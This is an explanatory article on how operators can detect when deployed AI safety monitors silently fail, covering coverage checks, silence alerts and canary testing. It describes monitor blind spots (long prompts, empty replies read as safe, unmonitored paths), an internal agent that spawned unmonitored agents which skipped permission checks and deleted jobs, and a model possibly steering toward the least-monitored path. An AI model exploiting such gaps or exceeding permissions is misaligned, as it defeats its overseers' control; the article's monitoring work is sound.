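# Detecting when a deployed AI monitor has silently stopped working or reversed

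## What a deployed monitor does and how it can fail unnoticed

In AI safety, a monitor is an automated system that scores the inputs, outputs or transcripts of another AI system for danger. Companies that offer large language models to the public run monitors to catch requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks and, more recently, models that act outside their instructions. The organisation that runs a monitor, called its operator, sees the items the monitor flags but almost none of the items that pass.

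A day with zero flags can therefore mean either that nobody sent anything dangerous or that the monitor has stopped detecting. Most software faults eventually show up through error messages or user complaints, but a user who gets past a bioweapons filter is not going to report it. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes a classifier whose accuracy drops from 95% to 80%. There is no error signal until someone supplies correct labels, and a periodic offline evaluation may find the problem only days or weeks later. A silent failure is a loss of detection like this one, with no error message and no visible change in routine metrics.

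### Three kinds of monitor

A *safety classifier* is a model trained to label text as harmful or harmless. It is usually much smaller than the model it guards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 3.5 to guard the larger Claude Opus 4. It scores the prompt, then the answer in batches of tokens (word fragments), so its input includes both a coded answer and the prompt that explains the code.

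A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a language model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes for each token. The model already produces these, so running a probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of its probes for Google's Gemini at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a language model doing the same job.

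An *LLM monitor* is a language model prompted to read a transcript and return a suspicion score or a verdict. It is the slowest and most expensive of the three, but the best suited to long exchanges in which no single message looks bad.

Large operators combine several kinds of monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such arrangement. In higher-risk uses, probes (which OpenAI calls activation classifiers) read the model's activations as it generates text. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses delivery to the user while a separate check decides whether to block the text. A fast classifier also screens every conversation for biological or cyber content and passes what it flags to a language model, which reasons about the safety policy and can block the response. Another monitor reads the model's chain of thought (its written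 reasoning) and its actions as it works, looking for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, and can pause or end the conversation.

Anthropic's newer system is also a cascade. A linear probe screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that the system flags 0.05% of production traffic, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to computation. This selective screening makes failures harder to notice, because if the first stage gives a dangerous exchange a low score, the second stage never receives it, even if the second stage still works well.

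### From a score to a verdict

Most monitors first compute a number. For the simplest linear probe the calculation is

s = σ(w · x̄ + b)

where x̄ is the average of the activation vectors over all the tokens of the item, w is a vector of weights that training has set, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The monitor flags the item if s reaches the threshold. A cascade may use two thresholds: the probe's verdict stands at both ends of the scale, and the expensive model decides the cases in between.

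Operators choose the threshold before deployment, using data they have labelled or believe to be mostly harmless. Kramár and colleagues picked the value that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Weighting false alarms more heavily makes sense because attacks are so rare. Whatever the method, the threshold stays fixed when the scores later shift.

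Four quantities describe how well the monitor does:

- The *true-positive rate* is the share of dangerous items that it flags.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- The *base rate* is the share of dangerous items in the traffic.
- The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random dangerous item scores above a random harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance, and below 0.5 the ranking is reversed.

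The two rates together make up the operating point, which depends on the threshold. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the threshold does not affect it.

Suppose a monitor scores 1,000,000 items a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous and 999,000 are harmless (a base rate of 0.1%). Its true-positive rate is 70% and its false-positive rate is 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
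| Dangerous | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | about 9,990 | about 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All items | about 10,690 | about 989,310 | 1,000,000 |

Only 6.5% of the flags are correct, even though the monitor is fairly good. The figures are invented but plausible. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports true-positive rates of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, measured for the whole layered system on deliberately difficult test sets. A false-positive rate of 1% would be intolerable if every flag caused a refusal, but it is modest for a first stage that only sends flagged items for closer review. An earlier version of Anthropic's cascade sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

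### Five failure states

A monitor can go wrong in five ways that matter for detection, and they affect these numbers differently. For the table, we assume that the scores of harmless and dangerous items follow bell curves of equal width, which gives the working monitor an AUROC of about 0.98. In the last two rows, the scores of harmless items have not changed, so the false-positive rate stays at 1%.

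| State | Caught | Missed | False flags | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 700 | 300 | 9,990 | 10,690 |
| Not running | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Returning a default score below the threshold | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Right ranking, wrong operating point (all scores one standard deviation too low) | 317 | 683 | 440 | 757 |
| Ranking lost (AUROC 0.5) | 10 | 990 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Ranking reversed (AUROC 0.3) | 1 | 999 | 9,990 | 9,991 |

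When a monitor is *not running* at all, its flags stop, which should be easy to spot. But an outage may affect only one route into the system and leave the total number of flags looking normal. This is how Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers could be absent from its human-feedback platforms for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

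A monitor that *returns a default score* is running, and its logs fill up with numbers, but the numbers carry no information. If the default lies below the threshold the monitor fails open: it lets through what it should flag. If the default lies above, the monitor fails closed, flags all million items, and somebody notices within minutes. The default may also strike dangerous items more often than harmless ones. Leong tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as a monitor under a cap on the number of tokens it could produce. When hidden reasoning used up the cap, the reply came back empty and the surrounding software turned it into a default score. Half of the simple harmless prompts got a real score at a cap of 46 tokens, whereas harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix needed 117. At a cap somewhere between those values, most harmless traffic gets real scores and most of the attacks do not.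 (The experiment does not separate the effect of harmfulness from that of length or of the suffix.)

When a monitor has the *right ranking and the wrong operating point*, dangerous items still score above harmless ones, but all the scores have shifted relative to a fixed threshold. After a downward shift, the monitor loses more than half of its catches, while AUROC stays at 0.98. An upward shift of the same size would catch 936 dangerous items but also produce about 92,000 false flags. This state is the easiest to repair, because it only needs a new threshold.

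Changing the threshold can't fix a monitor whose scores no longer rank dangerous items above harmless ones. At an AUROC of 0.5 with no useful information in the score, the monitor flags 1% of the dangerous items and 1% of the harmless ones. It loses nearly all its true catches, but these were always a small share of the flags, so the daily total falls only from 10,690 to 10,000. An operator could easily attribute that 6.5% drop to ordinary variation.

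In a *reversed ranking*, dangerous items tend to score lower than harmless ones, which makes the results in the table slightly worse than for a lost ranking. This can happen when a monitor has learned a feature that correlated with danger in its training data but correlates with safety in the traffic. Unlike in a lost ranking, the score still contains information, but the monitor treats low scores as a sign of safety when they now tend to indicate danger.

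### Why the operator has no labels

An operator who knew which items were dangerous would easily see all of this. Reviewing the flags provides some of this information. A sample of 200 flags would contain about 13 correct ones if the monitor were working, and probably none if it had lost its ranking. But a sample from a working monitor would also probably contain none on a day with 14 dangerous items instead of 1,000. Reviewing flags also doesn't reveal misses. In the running example, 300 of the 989,310 items that passed are dangerous, so a reviewer drawing at random would have to read about 3,300 of them to find one.

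Real rates can be lower still. OpenAI estimated before release that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with its GPT-5.6 Sol model would violate its harassment policy. Reading enough turns to find such rare violations costs money, and difficult subjects need specialists. For example, cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the short attack prompts that Kramár and colleagues used.

Automatic labelling is cheaper, but like the monitor, it is less precise when dangerous items are rare. In the running example, a labeller that wrongly marks one in a thousand harmless items as dangerous would produce 999 false labels a day, about as many as there are dangerous items. OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

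Privacy protections prevent some traffic from being examined. For the estimate above, OpenAI analysed only conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve models, and attackers may be less willing than other users to allow this. Customers with zero-data-retention agreements leave even less data to examine afterwards.

Reviewers may also disagree, because a request to find the weaknesses in a piece of code can read the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of the poor results on their own expert-curated test data. Uncertain labels make the measured true-positive rate uncertain too, and a small apparent decline may be due to a change of reviewers.

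### What changes after deployment

Monitors that worked at launch degrade mostly because something around them changes. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a monitor was built on and the data it now scores. The term covers several kinds of change, which have different consequences.

The *inputs* can change when users write longer prompts, switch languages or find new ways to disguise a request. This can damage the ranking, the operating point or both.

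The *base rate* can change while the monitor works as well as before. If dangerous items fall tenfold, to 100 a day, the monitor in the running example produces 70 catches and 9,999 false flags, or 10,069 flags in all. That is within 1% of the total from a monitor that can no longer rank items by danger. An operator who watches only the count would have trouble telling a drop in dangerous items from a failed monitor.

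The *meaning of "dangerous"* can change, because people decide it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic redrew the boundary between permitted and blocked biology content, with feedback from internal and external experts, so that its classifier would trigger on far fewer benign requests. Anthropic then retrained the classifier on new data. After such a revision, old test labels are wrong for every item between the old boundary and the new one, and a monitor that hasn't been retrained makes errors it did not make before.

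Finally, the *monitored model* can change. This affects probes most, because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. Monitors that read text are also affected, but less. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information into its chain of thought, so a monitor reading that text has less evidence to use even if its own prompt is unchanged.

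### How far monitors fall on unfamiliar data

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) provides the best current illustration of input shift. Using the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes each for deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and whether a situation is high-stakes. They tested each probe on held-out examples of the same type as its training data and on examples from other sources. The ranges below run from the worst probe to the best.

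| Behaviour | AUROC, familiar data | AUROC, unfamiliar data | True-positive rate at 1% false positives, familiar | The same, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.948–1.000 | 0.571–0.722 | test set too small | 1.8–7.5% |
| High stakes | 0.885–0.996 | 0.686–0.774 | 30.6–94.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Sycophancy | 0.928–0.976 | 0.802–0.879 | 60.2–86.5% | 1.8–20.0% |

The right-hand columns matter more to an operator than the AUROC, because AUROC averages over the whole range of scores and a monitor of rare events flags only the highest ones. On the new data, the high-stakes probe that did best on familiar data fell from 0.996 to 0.755 in AUROC, but its true-positive rate fell from 94.4% to 7.3%. In the running example, it would catch 73 cases a day instead of 944, with the same 9,990 false flags. These rates already assume a threshold reset to give 1% false positives on the new data, so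 recalibration would not have prevented the drop.

The deception result combines two very different outcomes. The training pairs contained the same true statement under two system prompts (the standing instructions to the model), one describing an honest assistant and the other a deceptive one. On a small outside set built the same way, where only the circumstances made an answer deceptive, four of the five probes stayed above 0.95. On 742 role-playing examples, where the answer itself contained the lie, the best probe scored 0.706. New data can evidently be more or less unfamiliar, and a test set that shares the training set's kind of deception will make a probe look more reliable than it is.

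These numbers may not be typical of a large deployment. The model is small, and Bajwa and Poesio note that a probe by the safety organisation Apollo Research reached 0.964 on the same role-playing set with a 70-billion-parameter model. Broader training data also seems to help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that more expressive probes, trained on a very diverse collection of falsehoods, work on difficult unfamiliar tasks, including long transcripts of sabotage and models lying about a hidden goal.

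The problem also occurs with large production models. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kramár and colleagues found that a standard attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight, missed 10% of short cyberattack prompts and 88% of long ones. Its false-positive rate on long harmless prompts was 0.0%, so its flags would not have revealed the failure. A probe that averages over tokens missed 99% of the long attacks, because a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt supplies only one nine-thousandth of the average. Prompted language models can fail this way too. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model prompted as a monitor, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash held steady. Training the attention probe on long prompts cut its misses on them to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost, but an operator can do this only if they already know which shift to train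 for.

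## Checking that the monitor is running, covers the traffic and returns real scores

An operator can learn a lot about a monitor without knowing which items are dangerous. The first check is whether every item that reached the model also got a real score. Software can check this continuously using few resources, and doing so would probably have ended an eleven-month gap at Anthropic within days.

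### Eleven months without a classifier

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a gap in the company's monitoring, and The Next Web reported the details. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, roughly 400,000 a day. Most could hold open-ended conversations instead of rating a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors as a red-teamer, someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses.

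The cause was a configuration flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The quoted wording is unclear about whether the classifier computed scores that the software then discarded, or computed none.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content in every human turn from the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 random red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmful as well as legitimate ends. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that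 the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The evidence is good for the 62 but thinner for the 378 red-teaming transcripts, where any misuse by an attacker hired as a red-teamer would have appeared. If 34 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. The scan was also an LLM monitor, so its results are reassuring only to the extent that Sonnet 5 can recognise dangerous biology.

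Anthropic took the discovery as a sign of "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The same document describes at least one other such issue, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts of a misbehaving model out of training data were misconfigured for several model generations, and nobody noticed until staff looked into worrying behaviour in a recent model.

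### Listing every path to the model

Checking coverage has to start with an inventory of every route by which a request can reach the model. For each route, the inventory should name an owner, the people who can use it, the models it serves, the monitors that should score it, the share of traffic they should score, and every configuration flag that can turn any of this off. Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A team that checked every route on a list with that omission would have missed any monitoring failure on those platforms.

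Anthropic's other incidents suggest that monitoring can miss traffic outside customer-facing products, such as tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

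Anthropic's monitoring also missed some internal use. Mowshowitz reports that an employee whose AI usage was not monitored gave an agent (a model that acts through software tools) an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which were also unmonitored and skipped permission checks because of old instructions. Staff found out because an agent deleted many other jobs. Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal agent use, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

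Traffic can reach a model by routes nobody planned for. The Next Web also describes how contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model directly. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking classifiers for biological content. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip.

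An inventory that people compile from memory or design documents will miss such things, so it needs a check against something physical. The servers that run the model can count every request they process. If T is that count and R_p is the number of requests recorded for path p, then

U = T − Σ R_p

is the number of requests that arrived by no listed path. Suppose the servers processed 1,012,000 requests yesterday and the listed paths account for 1,000,000. The other 12,000 came from somewhere, and the operator should find out where. This won't catch a stolen key that sends its requests through a listed path, because they count towards that path's total. For that, the operator also has to compare the list of active keys with the list of people who should hold one.

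### Reconciling requests with scores

Given the inventory, the next step is bookkeeping. For each path the operator divides the number of requests that have a valid score, V_p, by the number of requests served:

c_p = V_p / R_p

The result is the path's coverage. The division has to happen path by path, as an invented day of a million requests shows.

| Path | Requests served | Requests with a valid score | Coverage |
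|---|---|---|---|
| Chat application | 610,000 | 609,800 | 99.97% |
| Public API | 340,000 | 339,750 | 99.93% |
| Internal tools | 42,500 | 42,450 | 99.88% |
| Contractor feedback | 7,500 | 0 | 0% |
| All paths | 1,000,000 | 992,000 | 99.2% |

A dashboard that displays only the bottom row looks healthy, and a manager might well attribute the missing 0.8% to timeouts. The number of flags barely changes either. A working monitor that flags about 1.07% of items would have flagged about 80 of the contractors' requests, so without them the daily total falls from 10,690 to about 10,610. A hidden path can also carry a lot of traffic. For an operator that serves 50 million exchanges a day, a path with Anthropic's 400,000 would also be 0.8% of the total.

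An alarm should go off when the monitor's coverage of any single path falls below a threshold such as 99% over an hour, though whether this works in practice depends on several details.

The request count R_p must come from a system that the monitor does not control, such as billing records or the gateway that admits requests. If the monitor's own software counts the requests, those on a path that bypasses the monitor are missing from both the numerator and the denominator, so measured coverage stays at 100%.

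The operator should match request identifiers, not just compare totals. If 5% of requests have no score and the software scores another 5% twice after a network error, the totals still agree. A commentary on the Anthropic incidents, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), proposes that an independent service write an unalterable receipt for each task before admitting it. The receipt would contain an identifier and the version of the configuration in force. An automated job can then match receipts against later records and treat every gap as a risk. Recording the configuration version lets the operator see which change opened a gap.

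In a cascade, the operator should reconcile the counts at each handover separately. If the first stage sends 10,690 items onward, the second stage should have 10,690 results. Classifiers that score an answer in batches as the model writes it, like the one Cunningham and colleagues describe, can stop partway through the answer. For these, the operator should check that the last recorded score covers the end of the answer. Otherwise a request will count as covered even if only its first batch was scored.

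When a monitor scores only a sample of the traffic, an unscored request is normal, which complicates the arithmetic. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, one of Anthropic's monitors for internal traffic covers all the output from the most common agent software and 5% of certain other output with signs of tool use. A second covers 25% of the exchanges in which a tool call might have a serious effect. Anthropic also samples 0.2% of other internal API traffic with signs of tool use and, inconsistently, 0.02% of all traffic.

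If a working monitor scores each request with probability q, the chance that n requests produce no scores is (1 − q)^n. The next table gives the number of requests needed for that chance to fall below one in a thousand.

| Share of requests sampled | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 5% | 135 |
| 0.2% | about 3,450 |
| 0.02% | about 34,500 |

A busy path reaches even the last of these numbers quickly. A specialised tool with 500 requests a day, sampled at 0.02%, would need more than two months, so the operator can hardly tell whether its monitor has stopped. Raising the sampling rate on quiet paths solves this and takes little extra compute. Detecting a partial failure requires more scores. At 5% sampling, 40,000 requests should yield about 2,000 scores with a standard deviation of about 44, so a count of 1,800 clearly indicates a problem, while 1,950 could be chance.

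### Alerts that fire on silence

A heartbeat alert, also called a dead man's switch, is a faster check than reconciliation, which works on completed hours or days. The monitor sends a regular signal, and a separate system raises an alarm if the signal stops. That system must run on different machines and use a different messaging route, or a single fault can stop both the monitor and the alarm.

Electricity companies learned in 2003 why it matters to check that an alarm system is running. The final report of the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) describes how the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled at 14:14 on 14 August. Operators received no more alarms on their screens or in the alarm log, and did not know that anything was missing. At 14:41 the server that hosted the software failed, and the stalled software moved to a backup server,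 which failed 13 minutes later. Technical staff restarted the servers at 15:08, but the alarms still did not work, and the staff did not ask the operators about them. By 15:41 three major transmission lines had failed. Without alarms, the operators discounted telephone calls from neighbouring companies that had seen signs of trouble. The blackout that followed cut off power to about 50 million people.

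The lines went down because they had sagged into overgrown trees, but the software fault deprived the operators of time to react. One of the causes the task force listed was that FirstEnergy had no procedure to keep its operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working.

FirstEnergy's technical staff got an automatic page when the first server failed, but it reported only the server failure, not the loss of alarms. By 15:08 the computers were running again, but the alarms still weren't working. Similarly, a signal that an AI monitor's classifier process is running will keep arriving even if the process gets no traffic or the software discards its results, as Anthropic's software may have done. The signal should therefore come from the end of the pipeline, ideally from a valid score that has just reached permanent storage.

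The right time limit for a silence alert depends on the traffic. If requests arrive at random at an average of λ an hour, the chance that more than t hours pass before the next one is e^(−λt). On a path with six requests an hour, about 0.25% of the gaps between requests last longer than an hour. About six gaps begin every hour, so a one-hour limit would cause a false alarm about every three days. A two-hour limit would cause one about every three years. The operator can avoid this trade-off between false alarms and slow detection by firing the alert only when the path has served requests and no scores have appeared. The operator can also send a test item down every path every few minutes. If the item has a known correct answer (a canary input), it also gives some evidence on whether the score is right.

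An alert on a sudden drop in scores can't detect a path that has never had a monitor. The classifiers had been absent from Anthropic's feedback platforms since the first deployment, so the number of scores never fell. A rule such as "alert if the count is below 100" can also fail, because in many metrics systems a path that has never sent a score may have no entry in the database, and therefore no count to test. Generating the expected entries from the inventory, with a zero wherever no score has arrived, fixes this.

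### Keeping the log when blocking is off

Some users need blocking turned off. Red-teamers need to see what the model would say, and biologists inside the company may need answers that the public should not get. Neither reason justifies turning off recording. A monitor should have separate switches for computing a score, storing it and acting on it, and an exemption should turn off only the last. The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* also recommends keeping logging on whether or not blocking is on.

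For every calculation so far, it is enough to store a request identifier, the path, the score, the monitor's version, the action taken and the reason for any exemption. Because this record does not contain the text, an operator may be able to keep it even where a customer's contract forbids keeping transcripts. Anthropic could run its retrospective scan only because it still had the conversations. An operator that has neither transcripts nor scores can't find out afterwards what passed through a gap in monitoring.

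Separate switches would also have made the exemption visible. Anthropic's log would have gained about 400,000 entries a day marked "scored, not blocked, internal use", from some 50,000 people who were not employees. An operator can count exempt requests per path, compare the count with the number of people who should be exempt, and give each exemption an expiry date. Somebody still has to look at the count, though, and people get used to a large number that never changes.

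### Invalid replies that read as safe

A monitor can fail to return a score and still leave a row in the log. In Leong's tests, reasoning models used up their token limit before answering, and the software recorded a default score instead. At a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned 0 valid scores out of 100, but counting rows would have shown 100% coverage for all three.

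Raising the limit helps gradually, but o3 needed a much higher limit for attacks than for simple harmless prompts. An operator who tunes the limit on ordinary traffic can therefore choose one that is too low for attacks. Leong did not test whether the o3 thresholds apply to other models or scoring prompts, so operators should measure the share of valid scores on their own monitor at several limits, using long and hostile inputs as well as typical ones.

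The earlier example of a day with a million items can show how much this hides. In that example, 1,000 items are dangerous, and the monitor catches 70% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose the monitor now returns a valid score for 99% of harmless items but only 50% of dangerous ones, and the software counts every invalid reply as safe.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
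| Valid and flagged | 350 | about 9,890 | about 10,240 |
| Valid and passed | 150 | about 979,120 | about 979,270 |
| Invalid, counted as safe | 500 | 9,990 | 10,490 |

The monitor now catches half as many dangerous items, but the number of flags has fallen by only 4%, and 98.95% of items have a valid score, which would satisfy many service targets. The items without a valid score are worth reviewing because about 4.8% of them are dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all items. These figures are invented, but the higher rate of invalid replies on dangerous items follows Leong's result. If a monitor's invalid replies were unrelated to danger, dangerous items would be no more common among them than in the rest of the traffic.

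Leong advises treating empty replies as failures, not as safe abstentions. More generally, the operator should count invalid replies separately for each path and never record them as "safe" or as any other score. In the coverage formula, they belong in R_p but not in V_p. In a test of the monitor on labelled data, an invalid reply to a dangerous item counts as a miss unless the system would have stopped the item. The operator can decide separately whether the live system should retry, hold the item or pass it to another monitor, but the count has to be right in every case.

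Even within its token limit, a prompted language model can fail to return a valid score. It may refuse to discuss the material, answer in prose instead of giving a number, or give a score of 85 on a scale that ends at 10. The software that reads the reply should accept only a number within the permitted range. It should also store the raw reply and the reason generation stopped, which most model interfaces supply. A rising share of replies that stopped at the length limit is an early sign of the failure Leong measured.

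Probes have a similar problem. When a calculation fails, for instance by dividing zero by zero, standard computer arithmetic returns a special value that means "not a number". Comparing that value with a threshold always gives false, so a rule that flags items scoring at or above the threshold will pass the item without an error message. One extra line of code can prevent this by checking for the value before the comparison.

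If the software logs a default value in place of a missing score, and the monitor often gives harmless items that same value, such as 0, no later analysis of the scores can separate the two. An operator who inherits such a log can still look for warning signs, such as one exact value that becomes more common after a software change or clusters on the longest inputs. It is much easier to store a validity marker with each score from the beginning.

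### Publishing the share of traffic monitored

Outsiders who want to judge an operator's monitoring usually have none of these counts. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers monitors that read the transcripts of a company's own AI agents after they have acted. Its first recommendation is that companies report the fraction of model outputs they monitor, broken down by type of deployment. As far as GovAI is aware, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about this kind of monitoring.

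GovAI also asks for figures on what happens after the monitor reads a transcript. Companies test their systems with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the sort of harm a misbehaving model might do. GovAI wants to know what fraction of these reaches human reviewers, what fraction the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. It adds that these fractions mean little unless the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. According to GovAI, Anthropic had reported how often monitors flag such attacks but not how many remain after the later filters, and OpenAI had reported that its monitor flags everything that employees flag independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

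The share of attacks that lead to action is the product of the fractions that pass each stage of monitoring. If a company samples 25% of transcripts, its monitor flags 80% of the attacks it reads, a second filter keeps half of those and reviewers escalate 90% of what they see, then 9% of attacks lead to action. The 80% figure alone would give a very different impression. Later filters can discard many real attacks. For example, Mowshowitz notes that the second stage of Anthropic's pipeline cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two tests it also removed most of the true positives.

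Anthropic's August figures partly meet the first recommendation because they give a sampling rate for each type of traffic. But they don't give the volume of each type, so readers can't calculate the overall share of traffic that is sampled. Full coverage of the most common agent software could mean covering nearly all of the company's internal traffic or a small part of it.

One argument against publishing too detailed a breakdown of coverage by path is that it would direct attackers, possibly including the model itself, to the least monitored path. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring leaves out some agent use in ways that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict. Mowshowitz responds that every output, however harmless it seems, should have a small random chance of review, so that no exemption is predictable. If that chance were 1% and a model misbehaved 300 times, the monitor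 would have a 95% chance of reading at least one of those transcripts. At 0.02%, the model would have to misbehave about 15,000 times for the monitor to have the same chance.

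## Testing the monitor with inputs whose answer is known

A monitor can return a valid score for every request and still score the dangerous ones too low. To detect this, the operator needs inputs whose danger is already known. Live traffic contains few of them, so the operator has to add some, which are called canary inputs.

### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airports have tested their screeners this way for decades. Threat image projection inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether the bag is safe, the machine reveals that the threat was fictional and records the decision. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe threat image projection as a way to measure how well screeners detect threats. The principle is older than airport screening; Schwaninger and Wales quote a 1964 remark by Broadbent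 about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

The method may also improve detection, because people tend to overlook things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fictional threats increase how often a screener sees a threat. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* lists better motivation and vigilance among the benefits, but QinetiQ supplies the images for the UK's regulated programme and the page gives no measurements. A classifier doesn't lose vigilance, so for software the method is useful only for measuring performance. For the people who review a monitor's flags, it may both measure performance and improve it.

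Inserting test images was easier than measuring performance well with them. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) recommends pooling results until the sample is large enough and using a large library of threats that represent what screeners are supposed to find. It also advises accounting for each image's difficulty, which depends on the object, its angle, what overlaps it and how cluttered the bag is. All of this applies to AI monitors. If Monday's canaries are harder than Sunday's, the detection rate falls even though the monitor hasn't changed.

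### The procedure

1. For each category of harm that the monitor should catch, choose dangerous items and harmless ones. The harmless items should include some near the boundary, such as a student's question about how vaccines work. Two people should label each item independently and discard those they disagree on. A canary doesn't need to contain usable instructions, since a request for dangerous help is enough to test a monitor that reads prompts.

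2. Send the items in where real traffic enters, through a test account on every path in the inventory. If Anthropic had sent canaries straight to its bioweapons classifiers, they could have passed every test during the eleven months when those classifiers were missing from its feedback platforms.

3. Follow each canary to the last stage. In a cascade, the operator should record the result of the first stage, the second stage, any later filter and the human reviewer. Reviewers should not know which cases are canaries, but someone with the list has to stop a case before it leads to a banned account or a call to the police.

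4. Keep canaries out of training data and user records. A separate register should hold their identifiers, and every job that builds a training set or counts abuse should exclude them. This exclusion needs its own test, given that Anthropic's filters on training data were misconfigured for several model generations.

5. Replace some of the items on a schedule and keep the rest. The overlap shows whether a change in the detection rate came from the monitor or from the new items. Rules for airport libraries require at least 1,000 images and the replacement of at least 100 a year.

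6. Record the score as well as the verdict, along with the versions of the monitor, its prompt and the model it watches.

7. Fix the alarm level in advance. Run the test on a schedule and also after every change to the monitor or the software around it.

A monitor that checks the model's answers can't be tested with a prompt that the model refuses, because the answer will be harmless. Instead, the operator has to insert a prepared answer at the point where the model's output normally reaches the monitor. To test a probe, the operator has to run the canary through the live model each time, because stored activations would test the probe on the model that produced them, which may no longer be in service.

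### How many canaries

Suppose a monitor normally catches a share p of items like the canaries. If the operator sends n dangerous canaries and the results are independent, the chance of c or fewer detections is

P(X ≤ c) = Σ (from k = 0 to c) C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Take n = 20, a normal true-positive rate of 0.738 and an alarm at 10 or fewer detections. The expected number of detections is about 15, and the chance of a false alarm is about 1.9%. If the rate falls to 0.365, as it did after a model update described in the next section, the alarm fires about 93% of the time.

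Smaller declines are much harder to detect. The next table sets the alarm level for each sample size to keep the chance of a false alarm near 2%.

| Dangerous canaries | Alarm at or below | False-alarm chance | Chance of detecting a fall to 0.365 | Chance of detecting a fall to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2.5% | 72% | 17% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.9% | 93% | 24% |
| 50 | 30 | 2.3% | over 99.9% | 55% |
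| 100 | 64 | 2.0% | over 99.9% | 82% |

Twenty test items are enough to detect a collapse. Detecting a fall in the detection rate from 0.738 to 0.60 requires about 100. In the running example, with 1,000 dangerous items a day, that fall would mean 138 more misses daily.

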